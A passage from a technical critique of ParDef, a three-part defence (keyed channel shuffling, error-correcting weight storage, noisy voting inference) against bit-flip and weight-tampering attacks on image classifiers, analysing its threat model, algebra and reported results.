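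Stutz and colleagues provide the most useful later test on weights, though it covers only bit errors. During training they clip every weight to a narrow range, such as −0.1 to 0.1, which forces the network to rely on many weights. They then add either random bit errors or errors that an attack has chosen to raise the loss. The attack takes gradient steps on the weights as if they were continuous, then limits the result to a fixed number of flipped bits, with at most one per weight.

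With up to 320 chosen bit flips, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier fell to chance, about 10% accuracy, while one trained on chosen errors kept about 74%. Training on random errors alone also gave surprisingly strong protection against chosen ones. Protection did carry over in this case, but both kinds of error flip bits. There appears to be no published test of a network trained on bit flips, dense shifts and channel changes together. Tramèr and Boneh found that the computation needed to train against several types of attack grows in proportion to the number of types, and this approach would also require retraining the network.

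#### Combining specialised parts

An owner can also use a separate defence for each kind of attack, as ParDef does. In the worked example, shielding the sensitive weights while also cutting the minor gradients reduced both kinds of harm, because each defence dealt with what the other missed.

In practice, the parts of a combined defense may interfere with each other. Rotating a layer spreads its sensitivity over many weights, which leaves no small set of weights to shield. RADAR's repair would zero large parts of a network after a dense shift that another defense might have tolerated. Similarly, Tramèr and Boneh note that a combination of two image classifiers, each robust to one kind of change, may be robust to neither. A combined defense therefore needs its own tests, even if each part scores well alone.

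A defense also needs tests against mixed attacks. Tramèr and Boneh proved that for simple linear models, splitting one budget between two limits such as L∞ and L1 doesn't help the attacker. The first-order estimate is consistent with this, since combining half of each attack in the worked example raises the loss by about 5, less than the sparse attack alone. Mixing less similar changes was more effective, and a CIFAR-10 model kept 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose between small pixel changes and small rotations or shifts of the image, but 56.0% when the attacker could blend them. Someone who can rewrite a model file doesn't have to split a budget, and can flip high bits, corrupt a few channels and shift every other weight in the same edit.

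## How ParDef combines three defences

ParDef protects a trained network in three steps, without retraining it. Before deployment, the owner reorders and rescales the network's channels with a secret key, then stores the weights in an error-correcting code. The program that loads the model uses the code to check and repair the stored bits. Once loaded, the model runs each input several times with slightly different weights and combines the outputs. Duan and colleagues rely on the key mainly against structured attacks, on the code against bit flips, and on the repeated runs against small shifts in many weights. They aim to raise the attack budget needed and do not claim to make attacks impossible.

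### What the attacker can see and change

The attacker in this threat model edits the model file before a program loads it. The attacker knows the network's architecture and can read every deployed weight and the inference code. This is enough to compute gradients on the deployed model, account for rounding to 8 bits, and average over any random noise the defence adds.

The attacker cannot access the original weights from before the transformation, the key and the code that applied it, or the machine while it is running the model. In the strongest version, the key stays inside a trusted execution environment, such as Intel SGX or Arm TrustZone. This is a part of the processor that keeps its code and data separate from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Duan and colleagues assume that this separation holds, and they exclude physical attacks and side channels, which leak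 secrets through signs such as timing.

They also describe what remains if such hardware is missing.

| Where the owner keeps the key | Protection for the key |
| --- | --- |
| Trusted execution environment | Strong, including while the key is in use |
| Hardware security module (a separate device for storing keys) | Protected in storage and delivery, but exposed to anyone who can watch the preparation program |
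| Storage sealed by a Trusted Platform Module (a chip that releases the key only after a verified start-up) | Protected against offline tampering, but not if an attacker controls the running system |
| No secure storage | None |

The code and the noisy inference work the same way in all four cases, so only the reordering and rescaling depend on a secret.

The assumption that the attacker lacks the original weights is hard to meet, because many owners deploy a public model or a lightly adapted copy of one. The image transformers in ParDef's ImageNet tests are official checkpoints that anyone can download.

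### Step 1: reordering and rescaling channels

Duan and colleagues call the first step keyed channel reparameterisation. It replaces each layer's weights W and biases b with

W̃ = P · W · Q⁻¹ and b̃ = P · b

P shuffles the layer's output channels and multiplies each by a positive number. Q does the same to the input channels, and Q⁻¹ undoes it. The key consists of the shuffles and multipliers for all layers. Each layer's Q must equal the P of the layer before it, so that each layer undoes the previous layer's shuffling and scaling. The first layer's Q and the last layer's P change nothing, which keeps the network's inputs and outputs in their normal order.

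A two-layer network shows why the answers stay the same. Its output is W₂ · ReLU(W₁·x + b). The owner replaces W₁, b and W₂ with P·W₁, P·b and W₂·P⁻¹.

1. The first layer now computes P·W₁·x + P·b, which is P · (W₁·x + b).
2. ReLU(P·z) = P · ReLU(z), because P only reorders the numbers and multiplies them by positive factors.
3. The second layer computes W₂·P⁻¹·P·ReLU(W₁·x + b), and P⁻¹·P cancels.

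Suppose hidden unit A has incoming weights (0.6, 0.2) and outgoing weight 0.5, while unit B has incoming weights (0.1, 0.4) and outgoing weight 0.2. For the input (1, 2), A computes 1.0, B computes 0.9, and the output is 0.50 + 0.18 = 0.68. The key swaps the two units. It halves A's incoming weights and doubles its outgoing weight, and it doubles B's incoming weights and halves its outgoing weight. B now computes 1.8 and A computes 0.5, and the output is still 0.18 + 0.50 = 0.68.

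The rescaling half of this is the identity that Dinh and colleagues used to make flat minima look sharp. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) gives the general form, which has one free positive factor per hidden unit.

#### Extra rules for real architectures

Practical networks contain parts that break the cancellation unless the key obeys further rules.

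Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so the channels of both must be in the same order. ParDef therefore requires the same permutation on every branch before they merge. The multipliers must match too, because if the branches hold 2 and 3 and the key doubles only the first, the sum becomes 7 instead of 5, and no single factor can correct this for every input. In each of ResNet32's three stages, every block adds its result to the same channels, so the blocks must share one permutation for those channels, and only the inner layer of each block gets its own. In grouped convolutions, which process separate sets of channels independently, the key may shuffle channels only within each set.

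Attention, the central operation in transformers, compares two lists of numbers, a query and a key, by multiplying matching entries and adding the products. (This key is unrelated to ParDef's secret key.) The query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1) give 3 + 2 = 5. Swapping the entries in both lists still gives 5, but swapping only the query's entries gives 6 + 1 = 7. ParDef therefore applies the same permutation to both, and shuffles entries only within each attention head, one of several comparisons a layer makes in parallel. It does not rescale queries or keys.

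Transformers also restrict rescaling elsewhere. Many use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU for which doubling the input does not exactly double the output, so ParDef sets the multipliers there to 1. It does the same around layer normalisation, which computes an average and a spread across all the channels. In a standard transformer block, rescaling is therefore possible only in the value lists, the numbers that attention mixes together after the comparison, so step 1 is almost purely a shuffle.

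### What the key hides

Duan and colleagues argue that the key misaligns the attacker's gradients and spreads out local damage. The algebra of the transformation gives reason to doubt both claims, though these objections are not based on an experiment.

An attacker who computes gradients on the deployed model gets correct gradients even if the channels have been shuffled, because shuffling only changes the order of the gradients. If the most sensitive channel moves from position 12 to position 40, the attacker can use the gradients to find it at position 40 without knowing where it was before.

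When rescaling multiplies a weight by some factor, it divides the weight's gradient by the same factor, so their product stays the same. The table shows this for the two-unit network, treating the output as the loss.

| Weight | Original value and gradient | Deployed value and gradient | Product in both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Into A, first | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.3, 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Into A, second | 0.2, 1.0 | 0.1, 2.0 | 0.20 |
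| Into B, first | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Into B, second | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Out of A | 0.5, 1.0 | 1.0, 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Out of B | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.1, 1.8 | 0.18 |

Zeroing a weight, reversing its sign or multiplying a whole channel by 1.5 therefore does exactly the same harm with or without the key, not just the same harm to first order. For example, reversing the sign of A's first incoming weight turns A off and cuts the output to 0.18 in both versions.

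Changes of a fixed size are different, as the earlier rescaling example showed. Shifting every weight by 0.01 in the harmful direction raises the output by about 0.040 in the original network and 0.056 in the deployed one, so this key makes a continuous attack 40% stronger. The best possible multipliers would have reduced the rise only to 0.039, and a random key need not be close to them.

The claim about spreading damage has a similar problem. Every deployed weight is one original weight multiplied by a factor, so corrupting one deployed weight corrupts only one original weight. The rotation that Liu and Chen apply to language models does spread damage, because each stored number combines several channels.

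#### Who the key would stop

The key would hinder an attacker who planned the attack on a copy of the original model and then edited the deployed file at fixed positions, but the threat model assumes that the attacker has no such copy. With 64 shuffled channels, an edit meant for one channel would have a 1 in 64 chance of hitting it.

An attacker with a copy could also work out the shuffle. In the example, B's incoming weights changed from (0.1, 0.4) to (0.2, 0.8), but their ratio is still 1 to 4, which identifies B. ParDef doesn't reorder the network's inputs, so anyone with the original can match the first layer's channels by direction, undo that part of the key and move on to the next layer. Rounding makes the match less exact, but a channel with hundreds of weights has a very distinctive direction.

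Work on model theft supports this. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that disguise a private model's weights before sending them to an untrusted graphics card. Shuffling and rescaling the columns left their directions intact. Because the private models were fine-tuned from public ones, those directions still resembled the public weights, and the researchers used the resemblance to build close copies of the private models. Their attacker wants to steal a model, not damage one, but ParDef uses the same kind of disguise. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes an attack that recovers a hidden shuffle from a public checkpoint and the disguised weights, without querying the model.

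Duan and colleagues partly accept this. "We do not claim cryptographic secrecy", they write, and they say the step makes the sensitive channels harder to find. They add that 64 channels can be ordered in more than 10^89 ways and that rescaling makes it harder to match channels by size. They also accept that the statistics stored in normalisation layers may reveal rough groups of channels. The number of orderings hinders only an attacker who has to guess the order, and an attacker who reads gradients from the deployed model or matches directions does not have to guess. Even so, channel attacks in their tests succeeded far more often without step 1, which relabelling alone would not explain.

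#### How much the trusted hardware does

In the systems that Zhou and colleagues studied, the trusted hardware must undo the disguise for every query. ParDef's factors cancel inside the network, so the deployed model gives correct answers without the key that the hardware protects, and the disguise adds nothing to the running time.

The owner needs the stored key only when replacing it with a new one. Duan and colleagues propose that the protected environment use the old key to recover the original weights, draw a new key and encode the model again. An owner who keeps the original weights somewhere safe could instead encode those with the new key. Shuffling the already shuffled model also works, since two shuffles combine into another shuffle. With either alternative, the owner could delete the key after preparing the model, and would need trusted hardware only if an attacker might be watching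 the preparation.

Secrets protected by hardware isolation can still leak. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes a system whose protocol revealed its secret shuffles without anyone breaking into the hardware.

### Step 2: storing the weights in an error-correcting code

After rescaling, ParDef rounds each weight θ to a whole number between 0 and 255:

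q = round((θ − smallest weight) / Δ), where Δ = (largest weight − smallest weight) / 255

Each table of weights has its own Δ, which all its channels share. This can conflict with random rescaling, because a random key tends to make the channels' ranges unequal. In *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction* (2019), Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues give the example of a table in which one channel's weights run from −128 to 128 and another's from −0.5 to 0.5. With a single step size of about 1, every weight in the second channel rounds to zero. They also cite a case where rounding to 8 bits in this way cut the accuracy of MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, from 70.9% to 0.1%. Their remedy uses the same identity as ParDef, but they choose multipliers that make the channels' ranges equal.

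ParDef's listed settings omit the range of the multipliers. ParDef loses nearly the same accuracy on ResNet32 with step 1 as without it, so the multipliers are probably close to 1. Such multipliers would do little to disguise the sizes of the weights.

#### Blocks and parity bits

The code works on the same principle as the error-correcting memory described earlier. It adds parity bits (check bits), and the pattern of failed checks identifies the flipped bits if there are few of them. If there are more, the decoder usually reports an uncorrectable error. ParDef's blocks are much larger than those in memory, each holding 128 weights, or 1,024 data bits. The code's rate is 0.875, meaning that seven-eighths of the stored bits are data, so each block also has about 146 parity bits. ParDef uses a quasi-cyclic low-density parity-check (QC-LDPC) code. "Low-density" means that each check covers only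 a small share of the bits. This lets a decoder work in rounds, flipping the bits that appear in the most failed checks and then checking again. "Quasi-cyclic" means that the table of checks consists of small square pieces in which each row is the row above shifted by one place, which makes encoding and decoding faster.

The loader decodes every block once, repairs the blocks it can, and refuses to load the model if any block has errors it cannot repair. Unlike a signature check, it does not force the owner to fetch a clean copy after a few accidental errors. An attacker can still take the model out of service by damaging a single block badly enough, as with a signature check, and Duan and colleagues list this as a limitation.

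#### How many errors the code can repair

Duan and colleagues write that the code repairs sparse bit flips and maps small continuous shifts back to the correct values. A counting argument shows that the second claim has limits. With 146 parity checks there are 2^146 possible patterns of passes and failures, and the decoder needs a different pattern for each set of flips it repairs. There are more than 2^146 ways to flip 21 of a block's 1,170 bits, so no code of this size can repair every set of 21 flips.

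A continuous attack that moves every stored integer changes at least 128 bits in each block, about six times as many as the code can repair. The code can repair a continuous attack only if the attack changes few weights in each block. Otherwise, the best outcome is that the loader detects the damage and stops.

The damage from a channel attack depends on how the weights are arranged. The largest layers of ResNet32 have 36,864 weights, which fill 288 blocks. If one channel's 576 weights are stored next to each other, the attack ruins four or five blocks. If they are spread evenly over the layer, it alters two weights in each block, flipping at most 16 bits, which a good code might repair. The experiments randomise the "interleaving", which normally means the order in which data goes into the blocks, but the paper does not explain how this works.

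#### Storing altered weights as valid codewords

All of this assumes that the attacker changes the weights but not the parity bits. An attacker who can rewrite the file could update both, just as an attacker with write access to error-correcting memory can store false weights with valid check bits. The decoder would find no error and load the altered data.

Preventing this would require a secret in the code, and Duan and colleagues do not describe one. Their key contains only the permutations and multipliers, and they state that the code works fully when the owner has no protected key, so the code cannot depend on one. The loader has to know the checks to run them, and anyone who knows the checks can compute parity bits that satisfy them. Random interleaving would help only if the order were secret, and the paper does not list it among the secrets. The loader also checks version tags, but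 these are there to reject models prepared with an old key, and the paper does not say that they authenticate the weights.

Whether this breaks the defence depends on how many bits the attacker can change. An attacker limited to 50 bit flips might not have enough to change the parity bits as well. An attacker who can replace the file has no such limit, and at-rest tampering usually means replacing the file. The code is therefore better suited to accidental errors and to attackers who can flip only a few bits in storage than to the supply-chain attacker Duan and colleagues describe.

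A message authentication code would fix the problem because it is designed to detect both deliberate and accidental changes, as Song and others write in the specification of one such code, AES-CMAC. An owner who already has trusted hardware could keep the key there, compute a tag over the encoded file, and have the loader check the decoded weights against it. This would catch all three kinds of attack on the stored file, including valid codewords for false weights, and the error-correcting code could still repair small accidental errors.

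### Step 3: answering several times with noisy weights

The last step, adaptive robust inference, handles damage that remains after loading. For each input, the program runs the calculation five times, with a small random number added to every weight in each run. These numbers come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.0001. The program then averages the five sets of scores and converts the averages to probabilities.

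If the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely classes is below a threshold, the program runs the calculation 25 times with fresh noise and returns the class predicted most often. The owner sets the threshold on clean validation images so that about one in ten of them gets the repeated runs. For ResNet32 on CIFAR-10, the gap averages 0.69 with a standard deviation of 0.18, and the threshold is 0.69 − 1.28 × 0.18 = 0.46. An input with top probabilities of 0.60 and 0.25 has a gap of 0.35, so the program repeats the calculation.

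Duan and colleagues expect noise to smooth the network's decision boundaries and voting to outweigh local corruption. They do not rely on hiding gradients from the attacker, who may also average over the noise.

#### Why voting cannot outweigh a shared error

Majority voting works when the runs make independent mistakes. If each of 25 runs were independently wrong 30% of the time, the majority would be wrong less than 2% of the time. But all 25 runs start from the same stored weights. When an attacker has moved a weight from 0.5000 to 0.5314, the runs use values such as 0.5313, 0.5315 and 0.5314, none of which is near 0.5000.

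The small size of the noise makes this worse. The adaptive dense attack in ParDef's tests is allowed to move each weight by up to 8/255, or 0.0314. If that limit is in the same units as the weights, it is about 300 times the noise. Rounding with a step of 0.01 also changes weights by up to 0.005, which is 50 times the noise, and the network already tolerates that.

To first order, the random changes cancel, so averaging many noisy runs gives the same answer as the stored weights without noise. Most of the variation that the vote removes was added by the noise. Step 3 could still help inputs almost exactly on a boundary, where curvature matters and averaging may smooth out a small irregularity. The gap between the top two classes is also a useful warning sign, since attacked models send more inputs to the vote, but a warning only helps if something other than the corrupted weights then supplies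 the answer.

#### What noise of this size could guarantee

Randomised smoothing adds noise and takes a vote, which can give a proven guarantee. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) established the technique for altered inputs, with a guarantee that covers every change below a certain L2 length. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) added the noise to the weights instead, to protect a watermark. The watermark is a set of unusual images that the owner has trained the model to label in a particular way as proof of ownership.

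The guarantee covers attacks that change the weights by a total L2 length of less than ε. Accuracy on the watermark images is measured over many noisy copies of the model, where the noise has standard deviation σ. The median accuracy after the attack is at least the Φ(−ε/σ) percentile of the accuracy before it, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Attacker's total change | Median after the attack is at least |
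| --- | --- |
| 1 × σ | the 16th percentile before it |
| 2 × σ | the 2.3rd percentile before it |
| 3 × σ | the 0.13th percentile before it |

The guarantee fades once the change is a few times larger than the noise. Duan and colleagues do not claim such a guarantee, and their settings could not support a useful one. Their noise level σ is 0.0001, so a limit of 3σ would allow a combined change of only 0.0003 across all the weights in the network. The smallest possible edit to an 8-bit file moves one weight by one step, and with a step of 0.01 that is already 100σ.

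More noise would extend the protection only if the network still works with it. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) applies smoothing to the weights of language models to guarantee that further training within a certain distance will not destroy their abilities. The method depends on the models sitting in wide basins where performance stays the same under noise. Bansal and colleagues trained their watermark into the network under noise with a standard deviation of up to 1, 10,000 times ParDef's, and had to adjust the training to recover some of the ordinary accuracy this lost. ParDef does no retraining, so it can use only as much noise as the finished network already tolerates. Sun and colleagues' ResNet-34 lost more than half its accuracy under random shifts of 0.01, which is less than a third of the 8/255 limit.

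## What the tests of ParDef show

Duan and colleagues ran most of their tests on two image classifiers, ResNet32 (about half a million weights) and VGG16 (about 15 million), using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. They repeated each test with five random seeds, which changed the secret key, the arrangement of the coded blocks, the attack's starting point and the noise. They report only averages, so it is hard to tell whether a difference of a point or two is due to chance. The success rates in this section use their definition, which involves no trigger.

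### What the protection costs

Each pair of figures gives the unprotected network first and ParDef after it.

| Network and images | Accuracy | File size (MB) | Median time per image (ms) | Time if every image takes the slow path (ms) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-10 | 92.9%, 91.2% | 1.94, 0.57 | 1.29, 1.29 | 4.84 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.6%, 91.5% | 58.9, 17.3 | 2.85, 3.00 | 11.04 |
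| ResNet32, CIFAR-100 | 67.0%, 62.1% | 1.95, 0.57 | 1.25, 1.34 | 5.25 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 72.4%, 67.1% | 60.1, 17.7 | 2.91, 3.10 | 11.81 |
| ResNet32, Tiny-ImageNet | 53.9%, 51.5% | 1.98, 0.58 | 4.86, 5.14 | 19.84 |
| VGG16, Tiny-ImageNet | 61.3%, 57.4% | 60.5, 17.8 | 10.80, 11.56 | 41.85 |

ParDef lowers accuracy by 1.6 to 5.3 points. For ResNet32 on CIFAR-10, rounding and coding the weights lowered it by 0.68 points on their own, noisy inference by 0.38 and the key by 0.03. The drop from noise is surprisingly large, since the accuracy of Sun and colleagues' ResNet-34 barely changed under random shifts ten times larger.

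The files shrink by about 70% because ParDef stores 8-bit weights in place of 32-bit ones. Rounding alone would shrink them by 75%, but the parity bits and other extra data make ParDef's files about 18% larger than a plain 8-bit copy.

The median time rises by 0% to 7% over a 32-bit network, even though every image needs five runs, because the graphics card handles the runs as one batch. This comparison understates the added time. With rounding and coding only, ResNet32 took 1.18 milliseconds per image on CIFAR-10, and full ParDef is about 9% slower than that.

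The median also doesn't reflect the slow path, which handles about one image in ten with 25 extra runs and takes 3.5 to 4 times as long. Duan and colleagues report that the 90th percentile rises by 4% to 9%, but this figure also excludes the slowest tenth of images. For ResNet32 on CIFAR-10, the average time would be roughly 0.9 × 1.29 + 0.1 × 4.84 = 1.65 milliseconds, 28% above the unprotected median.

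More images take the slow path when a model is under attack. With VGG16 under dense shifts, 35.5% of Tiny-ImageNet images took it, which would raise the average time to about 22 milliseconds, twice the unprotected median. There are no figures for how long the loader takes to decode a model.

### Removing one part at a time

On ResNet32 and CIFAR-10, Duan and colleagues switched off the parts of ParDef one at a time and in pairs. "Coding" in this table includes rounding to 8 bits.

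| Parts in use | Bit flips | Channel changes | Dense shifts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 22.1% | 18.4% | 15.7% |
| Coding and noisy inference | 39.8% | 67.6% | 33.4% |
| Keying and noisy inference | 68.9% | 34.1% | 29.6% |
| Keying and coding | 41.2% | 36.7% | 42.3% |
| Coding only | 56.4% | 82.7% | 50.8% |
| Keying only | 74.9% | 46.7% | 53.4% |
| Noisy inference only | 77.8% | 74.6% | 37.2% |

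Used alone, each part of ParDef works best against the kind of attack Duan and colleagues designed it for: coding against bit flips, keying against channel changes and noisy inference against dense shifts. None is enough by itself. Even in the best result for a single part, the attack succeeds 37% of the time, and coding alone lets 83% of channel attacks through.

One weakness of the comparison is that switching off coding also returns the weights to 32 bits, as the file sizes of 1.94 to 2.11 MB confirm. A flipped exponent bit can do enormous damage in a 32-bit weight, so some of the protection against bit flips comes from 8-bit storage, which doesn't require coding. The table has no row for a network with 8-bit weights and no parity bits, which would have separated the two effects.

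The attack budgets for the removal test are also missing, and so is a row for the unprotected network. In a separate test of the same network with 75 flips, full ParDef failed on 45.0% of images, about twice the 22.1% in the removal test, so the removal test probably used fewer flips. For dense shifts, an attack with a limit of 8/255 fooled the unprotected ResNet32 on only 20% of images, while the versions with one part failed on 37% to 53% in the removal test. Either the removal test used a larger limit, or a single part can be worse than no defence.

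#### Results that the design does not explain

Adding the key to the other two parts cut the success of channel attacks from 67.6% to 18.4%. But the algebra of the key showed that shuffling channels should not hinder an attacker who computes gradients on the deployed network. The attack may have chosen its channels on the original network and then changed the same positions in the shuffled one. The threat model excludes that attacker.

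The channel attack that Duan and colleagues adapted to ParDef somewhat supports this explanation. It uses statistics from the normalisation layers to guess which deployed channels belong together, whereas an attacker with gradients from the deployed network does not need to guess.

The effect of the noise is harder to explain. Adding noisy inference to keying and coding cut the success of dense attacks from 42.3% to 15.7%, but a vote among nearly identical copies of a corrupted network should not undo the attack on a quarter of the images. Duan and colleagues also varied the noise level, the number of runs and five other settings, and found that raising the noise or the number of runs above the default helped only slightly.

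The ParDef paper measures gradient sizes in each layer of ResNet32 as evidence of why ParDef works. Layers 10 to 18 had sharp peaks before protection and much lower ones after it, which the paper interprets as a sign that altered weights do less harm. But rescaling can flatten such peaks without making a network any safer, and ParDef's multipliers are probably too close to 1 to flatten them much. Rounding to 8 bits and such small noise are also unlikely to flatten them.

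### Attackers who know the design

Duan and colleagues also gave the attacker knowledge of ParDef. In the adaptive attacks, each attack mainly targets one part of the defence:

- The bit-flip attack estimates the effect of each bit by averaging over 20 noisy copies of the weights, then packs 50 flips into a few coded blocks to overload the decoder.
- The channel attack studies the ten most sensitive channels in each layer, groups them using normalisation statistics and changes five.
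- The dense attack averages gradients over five noisy copies and pushes the two most likely classes closer together. It moves each weight by at most 8/255.

The joint attacks keep the same budgets and combine the tactics. For example, the joint channel attack also averages its gradients over the noise. The three numbers in each cell are the success rates against the unprotected network, against ParDef with the adaptive attack, and against ParDef with the joint attack.

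| Network and images | Bit flips (%) | Channel changes (%) | Dense shifts (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-10 | 82, 40, 48 | 93, 51, 60 | 20, 5, 10 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 71, 34, 42 | 89, 40, 49 | 23, 11, 15 |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-100 | 76, 40, 46 | 90, 52, 63 | 30, 7, 12 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 72, 35, 43 | 89, 59, 68 | 26, 19, 24 |
| ResNet32, Tiny-ImageNet | 85, 41, 50 | 91, 61, 70 | 59, 12, 18 |
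| VGG16, Tiny-ImageNet | 81, 37, 45 | 80, 58, 66 | 50, 14, 20 |

ParDef lowered the attacks' success rate in every case, but by very different amounts. Duan and colleagues report a reduction of about 40% to 70% under adaptive attacks, but their own figures range from 25% to 80%.

Channel changes remain the most damaging. The joint attack succeeds on 49% to 70% of images after changing only five channels. With ParDef, ResNet32 on CIFAR-10 would be right about 36% of the time after this attack, compared with 6% for the unprotected network, but that is still too low for the network to be usable.

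ParDef's weakest result is for dense shifts on VGG16 and CIFAR-100, where the joint attack succeeds on 24.4% of images, compared with 25.7% for the ordinary attack on the unprotected network. The owner would have been better off without the defence in this case, because ParDef also starts with lower accuracy. Its accuracy would fall from 67.1% to about 50.8%, while the unprotected network's would fall from 72.4% to about 53.8%.

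The low success rates elsewhere in the dense column are weak evidence that ParDef works, because the attack did little damage even to the unprotected CIFAR networks. Two of the adaptive attacks also have odd goals, which differ from making a loaded model give wrong answers. One packs flips into a few blocks, which should make the loader refuse the model, and the other narrows the gap between classes, which sends more images to the vote.

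### Damaged blocks that should have stopped the load

Duan and colleagues tested the code separately by flipping 50 bits in the coded file. The decoder repaired 64% to 70% of the damaged blocks, and detected but could not repair another 29% to 36%. It decoded the remaining 0.4% to 0.6% into wrong weights without reporting an error.

The share of unrepaired blocks is surprisingly high. ResNet32 has roughly 3,800 blocks and VGG16 about 115,000. Fifty flips scattered over that many blocks would nearly all land in separate ones, and a useful code can repair a single flip. So either the attack put many flips in the same blocks, or the decoder is weak.

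Rearranging the weights can prevent this kind of pile-up. The newer defence that Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) describe in *SANAI* protects the high bits of a network's most sensitive layers with a code and hides the parity in the low bits of other weights. In one test, 500 chosen flips in a ResNet-18 overloaded 22 blocks when neighbouring weights shared a block, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10.1%. When a secret key scattered neighbouring weights across blocks, the same flips put at most three errors in any block, and the decoder restored accuracy to 94.9%. ParDef also randomises its interleaving, but the number of unrepaired blocks suggests that it scatters an attacker's flips much less well.

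Only 1% to 2% of the blocks that ParDef's decoder fails to repair are silent errors. Rahaman and colleagues found that a hardware version of their checker, with just 14 parity bits per block, silently miscorrected 44% to 47% of blocks that had more errors than it could repair. ParDef has about ten times as many parity bits per block, so its decoder is much less likely to mistake one set of weights for another.

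#### What counted as a successful attack

The loader is supposed to reject a model with even one block that the decoder can't repair. Suppose an attack damages five blocks and the decoder has a 68% chance of repairing each. It would repair all five only about 15% of the time. In the other 85% of cases, the loader should reject the model, which would then give no answers.

Duan and colleagues do not explain how they scored a rejected model. The success rates of bit-flip attacks on ParDef should be close to zero if they counted rejection as a failed attack, or close to 100% if they counted it as a successful one. The reported rates of 34% to 50% suggest that they let damaged models load and answer.

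If so, the reported figures are for a system that raises an alarm and then uses the weights anyway. A loader that followed the design would give far fewer wrong answers than the tests suggest, but it would be unavailable after most attacks.

The accuracy figures raise a further problem. In a test with 75 flips made before loading, the attack succeeded on 45.02% of the CIFAR-10 images that ResNet32 with ParDef had classified correctly. The network's accuracy before the attack was 91.24%, so it should still classify 50.16% of all images correctly, plus any that the attack happened to change from wrong to right. The reported accuracy is exactly 50.16%, which would mean there were no such images.

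The same calculation matches the reported accuracy to within about 0.01 points for both networks on all three image sets. On Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet32 started with almost half its answers wrong, and it would be strange if the altered weights had corrected none of them. Duan and colleagues may have calculated these accuracies from the success rates instead of measuring them.

### Flips made after loading

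The same test included a run-time version, which flipped 75 bits in memory after the loader had decoded the model. The key and the noisy inference still applied, but the code could no longer help.

| Network and images | Success, flips before loading | Success, flips after loading | Accuracy, flips after loading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-10 | 45.0% | 70.4% | 27.4% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 44.0% | 68.2% | 28.4% |
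| ResNet32, CIFAR-100 | 47.4% | 72.9% | 17.2% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 44.3% | 69.2% | 20.6% |
| ResNet32, Tiny-ImageNet | 48.5% | 73.4% | 13.7% |
| VGG16, Tiny-ImageNet | 49.2% | 74.9% | 14.8% |

Run-time flips succeed 68% to 75% of the time, close to the 68.9% for ParDef without coding in the removal test. Duan and colleagues conclude that most of the protection against bit flips comes from the load-time checks, and they leave run-time attacks to hardware such as error-correcting memory. One of the reported accuracies looks wrong. A success rate of 68.16% should leave VGG16 with at least 29.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, if its clean accuracy was the same as in the main test, but the paper gives 28.4%.

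The run-time test used bit flips chosen by gradient, but an attacker does not need gradients. In Abumandour and colleagues' median attack on a real machine, Rowhammer flips reduced four language models to chance accuracy, and the attacker did not read any weights.

### Image transformers

Duan and colleagues also applied ParDef to DeiT-Tiny and DeiT-Small, two image transformers with about 5 million and 22 million weights. They used the official pretrained models for ImageNet and fine-tuned those models for 50 epochs for CIFAR-100. The attacks could flip 100 bits, move every weight by up to 16/255, or change 7 hidden dimensions in the smaller model and 14 in the larger. In each pair of results, the unprotected model comes first.

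| Model and images | Accuracy | Bit flips | Dimension changes | Dense shifts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeiT-Tiny, ImageNet | 72.2%, 70.8% | 96.7%, 43.5% | 91.4%, 54.2% | 57.6%, 18.9% |
| DeiT-Small, ImageNet | 79.9%, 77.8% | 92.5%, 39.8% | 88.7%, 50.8% | 52.6%, 16.3% |
| DeiT-Tiny, CIFAR-100 | 84.1%, 82.5% | 91.5%, 38.9% | 87.9%, 49.6% | 43.8%, 12.8% |
| DeiT-Small, CIFAR-100 | 88.4%, 85.9% | 89.9%, 36.5% | 85.4%, 47.3% | 40.3%, 11.4% |

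The results for the transformers resemble those for the older networks. Accuracy falls by 1.4 to 2.5 points, files shrink by about 70%, and the median time rises by about 6%. The defence seems to work on a different architecture too, at least against attacks not designed to get around it. Duan and colleagues did not repeat the adaptive attacks on the transformers or compare ParDef with other defences on them.

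Changing a few hidden dimensions still defeats ParDef on about half of the images, down from around 90%. This drop is larger than expected, given that the key is almost purely a shuffle in a transformer.

An attacker with the public ImageNet models could also undo the shuffle. In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) matched shuffled and rescaled weights to public pretrained weights by comparing their directions, with over 98% accuracy. Their tests on fine-tuned models included an image transformer. None of ParDef's tests includes such an attacker.

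### What the tests leave out

#### Attacks that keep the network accurate

All the attacks in the tests, including the one called ProFlip, make a network misclassify ordinary images. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021) designed ProFlip to plant a backdoor, but Duan and colleagues measure its success without a trigger. They also credit the ProFlip paper to other researchers and give it a different subtitle.

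The difference greatly affects the results. *Hardly Perceptible Trojan Attack against Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2022) gives ProFlip's published result on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Twelve flips made the network assign the attacker's label to 97.9% of triggered images, while accuracy on normal images fell from 93.1% to 90.3%. That attack could score as little as 3% by Duan and colleagues' measure. The newer attack in the same comparison needed ten flips and left accuracy at 94.8%, so it could score close to zero.

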